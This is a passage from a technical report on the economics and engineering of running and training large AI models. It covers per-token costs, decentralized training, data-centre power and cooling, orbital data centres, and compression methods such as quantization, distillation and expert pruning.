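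Chips with very fast memory run into the same problem. Groq's accelerators keep all their data in small memories on the chip itself, so it takes many of them to hold a model. *The xPU-athalon* (Golden, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight kinds of AI hardware and calculated that Llama 3.1 70B needs between 2 and 576 accelerators, depending on the kind. Groq was among the best options for decode only when the calculations left out communication between chips.

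### What a token costs on a quiet and a busy machine

LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that K3 produced about 113 tokens per second for a single sequence, or 423 with a small model predicting tokens ahead. With large batches and separate GPUs for prefill and decode, throughput was 2,633 tokens per second per GPU.

Runpod's *Deploying Kimi K3 in 4 Bit on a Single 8xB300 Pod* prices a server that can hold the model at $71.92 an hour. Combining the two sources gives a rough cost per million tokens.

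| Kimi K3 on eight rented GPUs | Tokens per second | Cost per million, always busy | Cost per million, busy 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One user | 113 | $177 | $1,770 |
| One user, with guessed tokens | 423 | $47 | $470 |
| Large batches | 21,000 | $0.95 | $9.50 |

The large-batch row is optimistic because a single server has too little cache memory for very large batches of long conversations, and such throughput figures often count input tokens, which are cheaper to process than output tokens. Even if the true cost is five times as high, a full batch costs about a tenth as much per token as the best single-user result. Moonshot AI charges $15 per million output tokens, so a person who rents the server for one conversation pays at least three times the public price, even if the server generates output continuously.

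Renting for short periods doesn't entirely solve this. Runpod reports that downloading the weights takes 20 to 30 minutes and loading them takes about 30 more, so the customer may pay $60 to $72 before the model produces its first token. Keeping the weights on a network drive costs about $100 a month and avoids repeated downloads.

Energy per token follows the same pattern, because a chip that is waiting for memory still draws a lot of power. Golden and colleagues found that NVIDIA GPUs drew 45% to 60% of their rated maximum power during decode. For an H100 rated at 700 W, that is 315 to 420 W. If the H100 runs Llama 70B with 8-bit weights for one user, it can produce at most 48 tokens per second, so each token takes at least 6.6 to 8.8 joules. With 32 users whose caches fill the rest of its memory, it could produce about 1,340 tokens per second. Each token would then take about half a joule,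 even at the full 700 W.

Golden and colleagues found that specialized accelerators from the Cerebras, SambaNova and Gaudi lines drew 10% to 60% more power when idle than NVIDIA and AMD GPUs did. Owners have to keep these machines busy to get the efficiency their makers advertise.

### When a private machine is cheaper

A private machine can compete if its owner has enough work to fill it. It doesn't matter whether the requests come from thousands of customers or from one company. A company that wants to summarize a million documents overnight can process hundreds at once, and a single programmer can run many agents at the same time.

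A DGX Station costs $125,990, or about $3.60 an hour if its owner spreads the price over four years. Electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour adds 24 cents an hour. Suppose the machine runs a model with 100 billion weights at 4 bits each and uses all of them for every token. Its HBM can supply the weights 142 times per second, so one continuous user would pay at least $7.50 per million tokens. If the machine is busy only 10% of the time, the cost rises to about $70. If it constantly processes 64 short documents at once, the cost falls to about 12 cents, before counting the time to read their caches.

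For K3, the comparison depends on the kind of work. At $71.92 an hour, the Runpod server would have to produce 4.8 million output tokens an hour, or about 1,330 per second, to match Moonshot's output price. But coding agents take in far more tokens than they produce, and Moonshot charges for input too. The median turn in SemiAnalysis's recordings had 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. Moonshot AI says that more than 90% of input in coding work comes from its cache. At 90%, such a turn would cost about 9 cents through Moonshot's service, including less than one cent for output.

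The server would therefore pay for itself at about 820 turns an hour. To reach that rate with eight sessions, the most SemiAnalysis could run before the cache overflowed, each session would have to finish a turn every 35 seconds. This seems achievable for agents that work without a break, but probably not for programmers who stop to read the results. The saving also disappears if the company keeps paying for the server while it sits idle overnight.

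### How much computing training takes

Training has no shortage of work to batch, because the developer already has the text and can process millions of tokens together. The problem is the total amount of arithmetic. A common estimate is:

operations for training = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Reading a token accounts for two of the six operations, as in inference. The other four come from working backwards through the model to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much arithmetic as reading the token.

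Moonshot AI's K3 has 104 billion active parameters. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, an assumed but plausible number, the training took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. The table shows how long that would take at 40% of peak speed with 16-bit numbers. It leaves out failed experiments and the later stages of training that turn a text predictor into an assistant.

| Machine | Peak 16-bit arithmetic | Time to train K3 |
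|---|---|---|
| DGX Station | About 2.5 PFLOPS | About 600 years |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 288 PFLOPS | 5 years |
| 100 MW site with 40,000 GPUs | 160,000 PFLOPS | 3.4 days |

Jetson Thor would need about 1,400 years, even if the whole job could use its much faster 4-bit arithmetic.

Memory is another obstacle. Besides the weights, a training system must store the latest correction to each weight and a running record of earlier corrections. A standard method uses 16 bytes per weight, or 45 TB for K3's 2.8 trillion weights. That is more than the HBM of two Vera Rubin racks, or the total memory of 60 DGX Stations.

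Small machines can still do some training. A DGX Station could train a 5-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in about a year, and adapting a finished model to a new task takes much less time.

### Why training normally needs fast links

Developers divide training among thousands of chips by giving groups of them different text. After every step, the groups must combine their corrections to keep all copies of the model identical. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) explains that the corrections take up about as much space as the weights, and that combining them sends roughly twice that amount through each participant's connection. For a model with 8.6 billion parameters at 16 bits, that is 34 GB. A home connection that uploads 300 megabits per second would need about 15 minutes for each step, whereas a step in a data centre takes less than a second.

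The copies also have to wait for the slowest one. Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A data-centre operator can replace the faulty chip and restart from a saved checkpoint. A system that stops for each departure would hardly make progress with volunteers who come and go every few minutes.

### Training over the internet

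Researchers have found ways to train with far less communication. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a language model with 72 billion parameters across many sites. Each site trained its own copy for 30 steps before exchanging anything, then compared the new weights with the old ones. It sent only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096 weights, rounded to 2 bits each, and carried most of the remainder over to the next round. This made the messages 146 times smaller. Since anyone with suitable hardware could join, a validator checked whether each site's changes improved the model before including them.

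Each round had 20 minutes of computing and an average of 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time. In an earlier run, INTELLECT-1, which trained a model one-seventh the size, the figure was about 82%. Lidin and colleagues give bandwidth limits of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. But the compression they describe leaves each site's update at about 2 GB, and downloading updates from 19 other sites at 500 megabits per second would take ten minutes, much longer than the 70-second average. The limits may have applied to each GPU instead of each site, in which case the connections were much faster than an ordinary household's.

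The run also relied on data-centre chips. It spread training among small clusters of them, accepting up to 20 sites at a time with at least eight B200 GPUs each.

Agora, from Pluralis Research, comes closer to training on equipment that people own at home. Avraham and colleagues used it to train Pluralis-8B over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of which had consumer GPUs. They divided the model into seven consecutive stages and gave each machine one, so a machine needed far less memory and no participant had all the weights. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run. Agora processed 63% as many tokens per unit of computing as a system of H100s in one place, and the model learned almost as well as in a conventional run.

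The table compares the scale of these runs with the estimate for K3. The last column shows how long one Vera Rubin NVL72 would take to do the same arithmetic at 40% of its 16-bit peak.

| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Time on one rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10²² | 2.6 days |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 6 days |
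| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 48 days |
| Kimi K3 (assumed tokens) | 104 billion active | 30 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 5 years |

Covenant-72B was the largest run of its kind when it appeared in March 2026, but it used about one-fortieth of the arithmetic estimated for K3. It answered 67.1% of questions correctly on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B. That is a good result for the method, since Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as many tokens, but Llama 2 dates from 2023.

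Adding more sites is hard because every site in the Covenant run downloaded the updates of all the others. With 200 sites instead of 20, each would download about ten times as much. *SPICE* (2026) tests having each participant exchange weights with only some of the others. When bandwidth was tight, sending fewer weights to more participants produced better models than sending more weights to fewer participants, and quality fell less as the number of copies grew.

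Slow links are a bigger problem for using a large model than for training one. A site in the Covenant run could work for 20 minutes between exchanges, but K3 uses experts in 92 layers to produce each token. If those experts were spread across the internet, with a round trip of 50 milliseconds, one token would take at least 4.6 seconds. Dividing the model into a few consecutive stages, as Agora does, would require fewer trips, but each user's data would still have to pass through every stage before the next token could begin.

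## How data centres deliver power and remove heat

Keeping a model's chips in one rack avoids slow links, but it concentrates their electricity use in a small space. A Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, roughly the size of a wardrobe, draws up to about 227 kW, as much as 190 average American homes. The building has to remove heat as fast as the chips produce it.

### From the grid to the chip

For a given amount of power, a higher voltage means a lower current, which heats the wires less. Grids therefore carry electricity over long distances at very high voltage. Chips run at about one volt, so a data centre has to lower the voltage in steps.

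NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* describes how power usually reaches the chips. The site receives alternating current (AC) at, for example, 35,000 volts, and a transformer lowers the voltage to 415. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries take over if the grid fails. Power supplies in each rack convert it to direct current (DC) at 54 volts, and converters beside the chips lower the voltage further. On-site generators can feed the same chain.

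Each conversion typically wastes 1 to 3% of the power as heat, according to McKinsey's *The shift to 800 volt DC at data centers*. *How AI Load Swings Reduce Datacenter Power Conversion Efficiency* (Joshi, Alenezi et al., 2026) uses manufacturers' efficiency curves to calculate the losses between the rack's power inlet and the chip. It excludes the transformer and the UPS, for which the table assumes a loss of 2% each.

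| Step | Power that gets through | Left from 100 kW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer to 415 V AC | 98% (assumed) | 98.0 kW |
| UPS | 98% (assumed) | 96.0 kW |
| AC to 400 V DC | 98.5% | 94.6 kW |
| 400 V to 51 V DC | 98% | 92.7 kW |
| 51 V to 1 V DC | 93.6% | 86.8 kW |

The last conversion step loses the most power because the current is so high. *Vera Rubin*, a SemiAnalysis analysis (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), reports that a Rubin GPU can draw 2,300 W. At one volt, that is about 2,300 amperes, more than ten times what a typical house connection can carry. The final converters must be right next to the chip, because even a few extra centimetres of metal would waste a lot of power at that current.

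The backup batteries only have to last until the generators start, and most sites use diesel generators. A central UPS normally converts AC to DC and back again, so some operators avoid both conversions by putting batteries in or beside the racks. *800 VDC Architecture*, an NVIDIA white paper by Huntington and Tu, describes a set of batteries that can supply 80 kW for 60 seconds. This takes 1.3 kWh, less than a humanoid robot carries. Racks also have spare power supplies. A Vera Rubin NVL72, for example, has four 110 kW units and needs only three.

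Training adds another difficulty, sudden swings in power demand, because thousands of GPUs calculate together and then exchange results together. NVIDIA reports that a rack's power can swing between about 30% and 100% within milliseconds. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) reports that some grid operators limit how quickly large users can change their demand, to 10 MW per minute in Alberta and 60 MW per minute in Denmark.

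NVIDIA has added capacitors to the Vera Rubin rack to smooth the fastest swings in power demand. They store 400 joules per GPU, which could run the rack at 227 kW for about an eighth of a second. Large batteries at the site can absorb slower changes. Swings also waste power, because converters are less efficient at low load. Joshi and colleagues calculated an efficiency of 89.5% for a load that alternates each second between full power and a tenth of it, compared with 91% for a steady load with the same average. A site with such swings would have to draw nearly 2 MW more to deliver 100 MW to its chips.

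### Power usage effectiveness

Engineers measure a building's overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = total power used by the site ÷ power used by the computing equipment

A PUE of 1 would mean the site used no power for cooling, lighting or conversion outside the racks. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) assumes a peak PUE of about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others. Data centres that rent space to many customers can be much less efficient. Song and colleagues use a breakdown in which computing takes 56% of the power, cooling 22%, and conversion losses and other uses 22%, which gives a PUE of 1.8.

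PUE leaves out waste inside the racks, because it counts everything that enters a rack as electricity used for computing. If a site has a PUE of 1.2 and a tenth of each rack's power is lost on the way to the chips, only 75% of the site's electricity reaches them.

The ratio can also get worse when a site cuts its power use. Suppose a group of servers uses 100 kW, including 10 kW for their own fans, and the building adds 20 kW. The PUE is 1.20. If the owner switches to liquid cooling and removes the fans, and the building still adds 20 kW, total consumption falls from 120 kW to 110 kW but the PUE rises to 1.22.

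### Why designers pack chips so tightly

Power per rack has grown more than fivefold since NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

| Rack | GPUs | Power per rack | Power per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 32 | About 40 kW | 1.3 kW |
| Blackwell NVL72 | 72 | 120 to 140 kW | 1.7 to 1.9 kW |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 180 to 227 kW | 2.5 to 3.2 kW |
| Kyber (planned) | 144 | About 600 kW | 4.2 kW |

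The Hopper figure is for four of NVIDIA's eight-GPU DGX H100 servers, which draw up to 10.2 kW each. It is consistent with NVIDIA's statement that the move to Blackwell raised power per rack 3.4 times. Chu and colleagues give the Blackwell range and the range of 180 to 220 kW for Vera Rubin. The 227 kW figure comes from Supermicro's cooling design. NVIDIA gave the 600 kW figure when it presented the Kyber rack in 2025.

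Huntington and Tu list successive generations of rack power equipment that can supply up to 145, 330 and 570 kW. Vera Rubin racks use the 330 kW generation, in which three 110 kW units are enough to carry the load.

Designers accept these densities because very fast copper links between GPUs have to be short. A signal in copper weakens as it travels, and the loss increases with the signal's frequency. The Vera Rubin rack has about 5,000 copper cables for these links, with a total length of just over two miles, or an average of about 65 cm each. Optical fibre reaches much further, but the devices that convert between electricity and light at each end use power. When NVIDIA introduced the Blackwell rack in 2024, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said optical links would have added 20 kW. That would have been about a sixth of the rack's power.

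Blackwell racks hold more than twice as many GPUs as Hopper racks did, which explains much of the first increase in rack power. Vera Rubin racks also hold 72 GPUs, so the next increase came from GPUs that use more power. Kyber racks hold more GPUs, and each GPU also uses more power.

Supplying 227 kW at 50 V takes about 4,500 amperes, and the copper bar that carries this current up the Vera Rubin rack needs its own liquid cooling. Lee, Wojda and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers* that a 1 MW rack would need about 20,000 amperes at 48 V. At 800 V, it would need only 1,250. Heat loss in a conductor rises with the square of the current, so the same bar would lose about 250 times less power as heat at the higher voltage.

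NVIDIA, Google and Microsoft are therefore developing equipment that distributes 800 V DC. NVIDIA expects this equipment to improve efficiency from the grid to the chip by up to 5% and to support 1 MW racks from 2027. The first version is a power rack that stands beside the computing racks and takes AC from an existing building. Larger units that supply up to 2 MW to a row of racks should follow in 2027, according to NVIDIA's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture*.

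Lee and colleagues identify safety as one of the main obstacles to using direct current. Alternating current drops to zero many times a second, which helps a circuit breaker stop it. Without those drops, an electric arc from a direct-current fault can last longer, and the building needs different breakers.

### Why air can't cool a modern rack

The flow of air or liquid that a rack needs follows from one relation:

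heat removed per second = mass flow × heat capacity × temperature rise

Heat capacity is the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree, which is about 4.18 kilojoules for water and 1.0 for air. If water warms by 10 °C as it passes through a 227 kW rack, the flow must be:

227 ÷ (4.18 × 10) = 5.4 kg per second

That is 5.4 litres per second, which fits through a pipe 5 cm wide. Cooling the rack with air that warms by 15 °C would instead take 15 kg of air per second, or about 13 cubic metres. The front of a rack measures roughly 1.3 square metres, so the air would have to move through it at 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h.

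A 40 kW Hopper rack needs only 2.3 cubic metres of air per second, which fans can move through the same opening at less than 2 metres per second. But fan power rises roughly with the cube of the flow, so moving enough air for a Vera Rubin rack through the same space would take about 180 times as much. Liquid cooling is therefore necessary at Vera Rubin's density, whereas for Hopper it was mostly a way to save energy.

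### Cold plates and warm coolant

The liquid flows through narrow channels inside cold plates, which are metal blocks pressed against the chips, so it never touches the chips themselves. In Vera Rubin, according to Chu and colleagues, the channels over each GPU are 0.1 mm apart, down from 0.15 mm. The narrower spacing gives the liquid more metal surface to absorb heat from. A layer of liquid metal fills the tiny gaps between the GPU's lid and the cold plate, and gold plating protects the copper from corrosion.

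Air still removed about 15% of the heat from Blackwell's computing trays. In Vera Rubin, cold plates also cover the memory, network chips and power converters. The coolant, usually treated water or a mixture of water and glycol, circulates in a closed loop and passes its heat to the building's water through a heat exchanger. Chu and colleagues estimate that one heat-exchange unit can cool about ten Blackwell racks, so operators will need larger units for Vera Rubin.

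If the pumps stop, 227 kW of heat would warm the water in a rack and its pipes by about 1 °C every second, assuming they contain 50 kg of water. The pumps therefore need backup power too.

Heat flows only from warmer to cooler things, so the coolant's temperature determines what can cool it. NVIDIA's design supplies coolant to the rack at 45 °C, using building water at 41 °C. A dry cooler, which works like a car radiator, can cool the building water with outdoor air alone. If it brings the water to within 6 °C of the air temperature, it can provide all the cooling needed until the outdoor air reaches 35 °C. With coolant at 25 °C, the same equipment would be enough only up to an outdoor temperature of 15 °C.

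Warm coolant therefore lets dry coolers work in more climates. Singapore is hot all year, but temperatures seldom exceed 35 °C, so a site there could in principle use only dry coolers. In Phoenix, where summer afternoons often exceed 40 °C, a site would still need extra cooling on many days, either from chillers, which are refrigeration machines with compressors, or from evaporating water.

Evaporation is efficient but uses a lot of water. Each kilogram of water that evaporates removes about 2.4 megajoules, so a site that removed 100 MW of heat this way would lose about 3,600 tonnes a day, or about one and a half Olympic swimming pools. A closed loop with dry coolers uses almost no water. NVIDIA calculates that supplying coolant at 45 °C instead of 35 °C also saves enough power for up to 10% more racks.

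Chu and colleagues report that most sites with Blackwell racks use water at 20 to 30 °C, although the racks can accept water above 40 °C. Some operators keep chillers as a reserve or to serve other equipment that needs colder air. Chillers cost about $0.5 million per megawatt, compared with $0.2 million for dry coolers.

Coolant that enters the rack warm can also absorb less heat. Chu and colleagues expect Vera Rubin to allow coolant to leave the rack at up to 65 °C. Coolant that enters at 45 °C can then warm by at most 20 °C, half as much as coolant that enters at 25 °C, so the pumps must move at least twice as much of it to remove the same heat. Vera Rubin racks have larger connectors and redesigned pipes partly for this reason.

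### How many GPUs a site can power

NVIDIA gives a figure of 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kW per GPU with everything included. Supermicro's standard unit allows 4.3 kW per GPU, and at that rate 100 MW would support only about 23,000.

Power settings probably explain much of the gap. Operators can limit each GPU to 1,800 W instead of 2,300 W. The higher setting raises the rack's power by about 20%, but Chu and colleagues say performance rises by much less. NVIDIA estimates that operators can fit up to 30% more GPUs at a site if they plan for the lower setting and move power to whichever racks need it most. Even so, a rack that draws 180 kW uses 2.5 kW per GPU before counting cooling. NVIDIA's figure therefore seems to rely on the racks rarely reaching their power limits at the same time.

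The largest sites are about ten times this size. Epoch AI estimates that in November 2026 the computing equipment could draw 1,037 MW at Anthropic and Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, 946 MW at SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and 824 MW at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. With a PUE of 1.2, New Carlisle would need about 1,240 MW in total. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

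Epoch bases many of its estimates on cooling equipment visible in satellite images. It expects about 80% of the estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. At that rate, it would reach about 3,600 MW by spring 2028. The largest project in Epoch's ranking, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 MW by then. Growth would therefore slow unless a bigger project starts soon and finishes quickly.

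### What limits new sites

Developers can usually build a data centre in 18 to 36 months, but Song and colleagues report that the necessary grid work takes 5 to 10 years. The total time they report from planning to connection varies widely by region.

| Region | Years from planning to connection |
|---|---|
| Amsterdam, Tokyo | 10 |
| Frankfurt, London, Virginia | 7 |
| Atlanta | 5 |
| Singapore | 4 |
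| Sydney | 3 |
| Dallas | 2.5 |
| Mumbai | 2 |

Grid operators in Denmark, the Netherlands and Alberta had stopped accepting new applications when Song and colleagues wrote in September 2026. Equipment is another bottleneck, since delivery times for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. Many operators used to serve applicants in the order they applied, which encouraged developers to apply early for projects they might never build. Britain, Germany and Texas now prioritise projects that are ready to go ahead.

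Some of the shortage exists only at times of peak demand. Song and colleagues cite an analysis that found the US grid could take on 76 GW of new demand, a tenth of its current peak, if the new users could cut their electricity use by 0.25%. Training is easier to interrupt than serving customers, because a developer can save a checkpoint and resume later. They also cite an estimate that interruptible computing is worth less than a tenth as much, per unit of electricity, as computing for waiting customers.

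Other developers generate their own electricity. *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (Uptime Intelligence, 2026) finds that the largest proposals are for campuses of several gigawatts that would run entirely off the grid. SpaceX's AI division is building a 1.2 GW power plant for its GPUs, according to *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026). In Ireland, data centres of 10 megavolt-amperes or more (roughly 10 MW) must now have generation on site or nearby. Large sites usually use gas turbines, but big turbines have waiting lists of several years, so some developers still face delays.

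Local opposition can stop a project that has both funding and electricity. In a Gallup survey from March 2026, 71% of US adults opposed building AI data centres in their area, and the share who told Pew that data centres are mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% to 54% during the year (AIAIAI.FYI, *AI data center map*, 2026). Water is a common concern. In Michigan, the Detroit City Council passed a resolution against unrestricted water use by data centres, and a nearby utility authority suspended one site's supply for 12 months.

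A proposed data centre in Cochise County, Arizona, faces all of these limits. SpaceX wants up to 6 GW for the site, called Colossus 3, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026). The company cites $3.6 billion in grid upgrades and may use gas turbines until the grid can supply the site. The state's attorney general has asked the county to delay a vote scheduled for December 9.

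### Data centres in orbit

A data centre in orbit would have nearly constant sunlight and no neighbours, but also no air or water to carry heat away. It could lose heat only by infrared radiation:

power radiated per square metre = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × temperature⁴

The temperature is in kelvins, and emissivity measures how well a surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator. At 50 °C (323 K) and an emissivity of 0.9, each face of a panel gives off about 560 W per square metre. A panel that radiates from both faces therefore needs 0.9 square metres per kilowatt. In practice it must be somewhat larger, because it also absorbs heat from the Earth and the Sun.

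In orbit, a 227 kW rack would need about 200 square metres of radiator, and a 100 MW site about 9 hectares, or 13 football pitches. Hotter radiators can be smaller because they emit more heat per square metre, 27% more at 70 °C. The solar panels would have to be larger than the radiators. Sunlight delivers about 1,360 W per square metre, so panels that convert 30% of it to electricity would need about 2.5 square metres per kilowatt.

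SpaceX asked US regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. Tests so far have been much smaller. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite with a single H100 GPU in November 2025 and ran a small language model on it. At 700 W, the GPU needs only about 0.6 square metres of radiator.

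## How models are shrunk for smaller machines, and how much ability is lost

Anyone without access to a data centre has to fit the model to the machine. Kimi K3, for example, needs about twice the memory of a DGX Station and twelve times that of a Jetson Thor. Engineers can store each weight with fewer bits, train a smaller model to imitate the large one, remove parts of the model, or leave some of it in slower memory. Each method sacrifices some ability or speed.

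### Quantization

A 16-bit weight can take about 65,000 different values, but a 4-bit weight can take only 16. To make so few values usable, engineers divide the weights into small groups and store one extra number, the scale, for each group:

scale = largest weight in the group (ignoring its sign) ÷ largest value the format can store

stored value = weight ÷ scale, rounded to the nearest value the format allows

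To use a weight, the chip multiplies the stored value by the scale. The table shows this for a group of six weights and a format that stores whole numbers from −7 to 7. The largest weight is 0.70, so the scale is 0.10.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.21 | −0.08 | 0.70 | 0.03 | −0.36 | 0.12 |
| Divided by the scale | 2.1 | −0.8 | 7.0 | 0.3 | −3.6 | 1.2 |
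| Stored value | 2 | −1 | 7 | 0 | −4 | 1 |
| Restored weight | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0.00 | −0.40 | 0.10 |

No weight is off by more than 0.05. But if weight C were 2.10, the scale would be 0.30, and B, D and F would round to zero. One unusually large weight makes the rest of its group less accurate, so engineers keep the groups small; K3 uses groups of 32. NVIDIA's 4-bit format also spaces its values unevenly (0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign), which gives more precision near zero, where most weights are.

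Storing each weight in 4.25 bits, including its share of the scale factor, instead of 16 makes the weights 3.8 times smaller and can give a single user answers up to 3.8 times faster.

The loss of ability is usually small. *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (Lee, Lee and Alistarh, 2026) tested three models with 4-bit experts and also rounded the numbers that flow into the experts to 4 bits. The table gives the average over six tests and the score on one of them, GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that take several steps.

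| Model | Parameters | Average, original | Average, 4-bit | Maths, original | Maths, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 82.4% | 81.9% | 94.4% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 billion | 80.3% | 79.0% | 85.1% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 30 billion | 73.3% | 72.4% | 89.5% | 88.3% |

The models kept between 98.4% and 99.4% of their average scores. Moonshot AI had already released K2.5 with 4-bit weights, which probably helps explain why it lost the least. Qwen3.5-397B lost six points in maths but nothing on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. An early mistake in a maths problem can spoil the later steps, whereas a multiple-choice question needs only one good decision. The other two models lost only about a point in maths, so the damage is hard to predict without testing each model. None of the six tests involves hours of work as an agent, where small errors have more chances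 to accumulate.

Each bit removed halves the number of available values, so errors grow quickly below 4 bits. K3 would have to be reduced to about 2 bits to fit in a DGX Station.

### Distillation

In distillation, a large model (the teacher) produces training data for a smaller one (the student). In the simplest version, the teacher generates answers with its reasoning, and the student learns to predict that text. The student can also learn to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which contain more information than the token the teacher chose.

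In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek used its 671-billion-parameter model R1 to write about 800,000 examples, then trained several smaller models on them, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Data from Epoch AI allow a comparison between DeepSeek's version of Qwen2.5-32B and Alibaba's own chat version. The figures for R1 come from DeepSeek.

| Model | Parameters | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
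| Qwen2.5-32B, Alibaba's version | 33 billion | 47% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled from R1 | 33 billion | 62% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 71.5% | 84% |

Distillation closed about three-fifths of the gap between the small model and R1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that need careful reasoning. It closed less than a third of the gap on MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowing facts from many subjects. The small model seems to have learned R1's way of working through problems more easily than R1's knowledge, and a model with a twentieth of R1's weights has less room to store facts.

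The distilled model needs about 17 GB of memory at 4 bits, compared with roughly 360 GB for R1. It isn't much faster for a single user, though, because it uses all 33 billion of its weights for each token, while R1, a mixture of experts, uses 37 billion.

A distilled model can also do better on tests than in use. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that distillation helps Chinese companies score well on benchmarks but is not a complete solution, and that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones with similar scores.

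### Removing experts or weights

Engineers can reduce the memory a mixture-of-experts model needs by deleting whole experts. They run sample text through the model, record how often the router picks each expert and how much that expert's output matters, and remove the least useful ones.

Removing half of K3's experts would shrink it from 1.56 TB to about 0.83 TB, still more than the DGX Station's 748 GB of memory. The owner would have to remove about 56% of the experts just to load the model, and that would leave no memory for a conversation. Removing experts would not speed up text generation for one user, because the router would still pick 16 experts per layer for each token.

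Researchers at the chip company Cerebras reported in October 2025 that half the experts in Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi K2 could be removed with almost no loss in writing code and using tools. A general-purpose model has many experts that rarely help with code. Removing them could do much more harm to other abilities, so the method suits a machine with one kind of job.

Lee and colleagues kept all the experts but set half of the weights in each one to zero. They kept two of every four pairs of adjacent weights, a regular pattern that lets NVIDIA's chips skip the zeros. Their software ran sample text through each original expert, then adjusted the remaining weights until the smaller expert gave nearly the same output. It put more emphasis on tokens for which the router weighted that expert heavily.

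With this method and 4-bit weights together, K2.5 kept 96.1% of its average score, Qwen3.5-397B kept 93.7% and Qwen3-30B kept 89.3%. Larger models can apparently do without more of their weights. Each original weight takes about 2.7 bits on average, including the record of which weights remain, so K2.5 would shrink from 595 GB to roughly 370 GB. The gain in speed was smaller, as the compressed models produced 1.18 times as many tokens on NVIDIA's B200 GPUs as the fastest ordinary 4-bit version.

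Compression again reduced maths ability most. Qwen3.5-397B's score fell from 85.1% to 71.7% on GSM8K, a maths test, but only from 89.5% to 87.0% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. With an older compression method, JSQ, its maths score fell to 4.6%, while its MMLU score was still 84.3%. Someone who tested that version only on general knowledge would have missed the loss in maths.

### Keeping part of the model in slower memory

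A machine can also run the model without shrinking it, by keeping some of its weights outside the fastest memory. The answers are the same but take longer. A solid-state drive is too slow for a comfortable conversation with K3, but ordinary memory is much faster.

GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has 744 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them per token. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, says that it runs on a DGX Station at 4 bits. At that precision, it would take up about 420 GB. If 230 GB goes in the HBM and the rest in the slower LPDDR, the machine reads about 10 GB per token from the LPDDR, which takes 26 milliseconds. That limits it to just under 40 tokens per second, which is still faster than most people read. If the whole model fitted in HBM, the limit would be about 315 tokens per second.

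The slowdown has been measured on much cheaper equipment. In February 2025, KTransformers, open-source software from Tsinghua University and its partners, ran a 4-bit version of R1 using 14 GB of GPU memory and 382 GB of ordinary server memory. The model produced about 9 to 11 tokens per second.

Offloading works best for one user at a time. When a machine serves many users, their tokens mostly need different experts, so it has to read much more of its slow memory at every step.

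### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

People who run a model on their own machine normally have to use an open-weight one, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the weights of their best models. Researchers express the gap between open and closed models as a lag, the time since the best closed models first matched the current ability of open ones.

| Date of estimate | Ability compared | Lag |
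|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | General, models that fit one consumer GPU | 6 to 12 months |
| First half of 2026 | General, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| First half of 2026 | General, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| May 2026 | General, combined index | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
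| December 2026 | General, combined index | 3 months |

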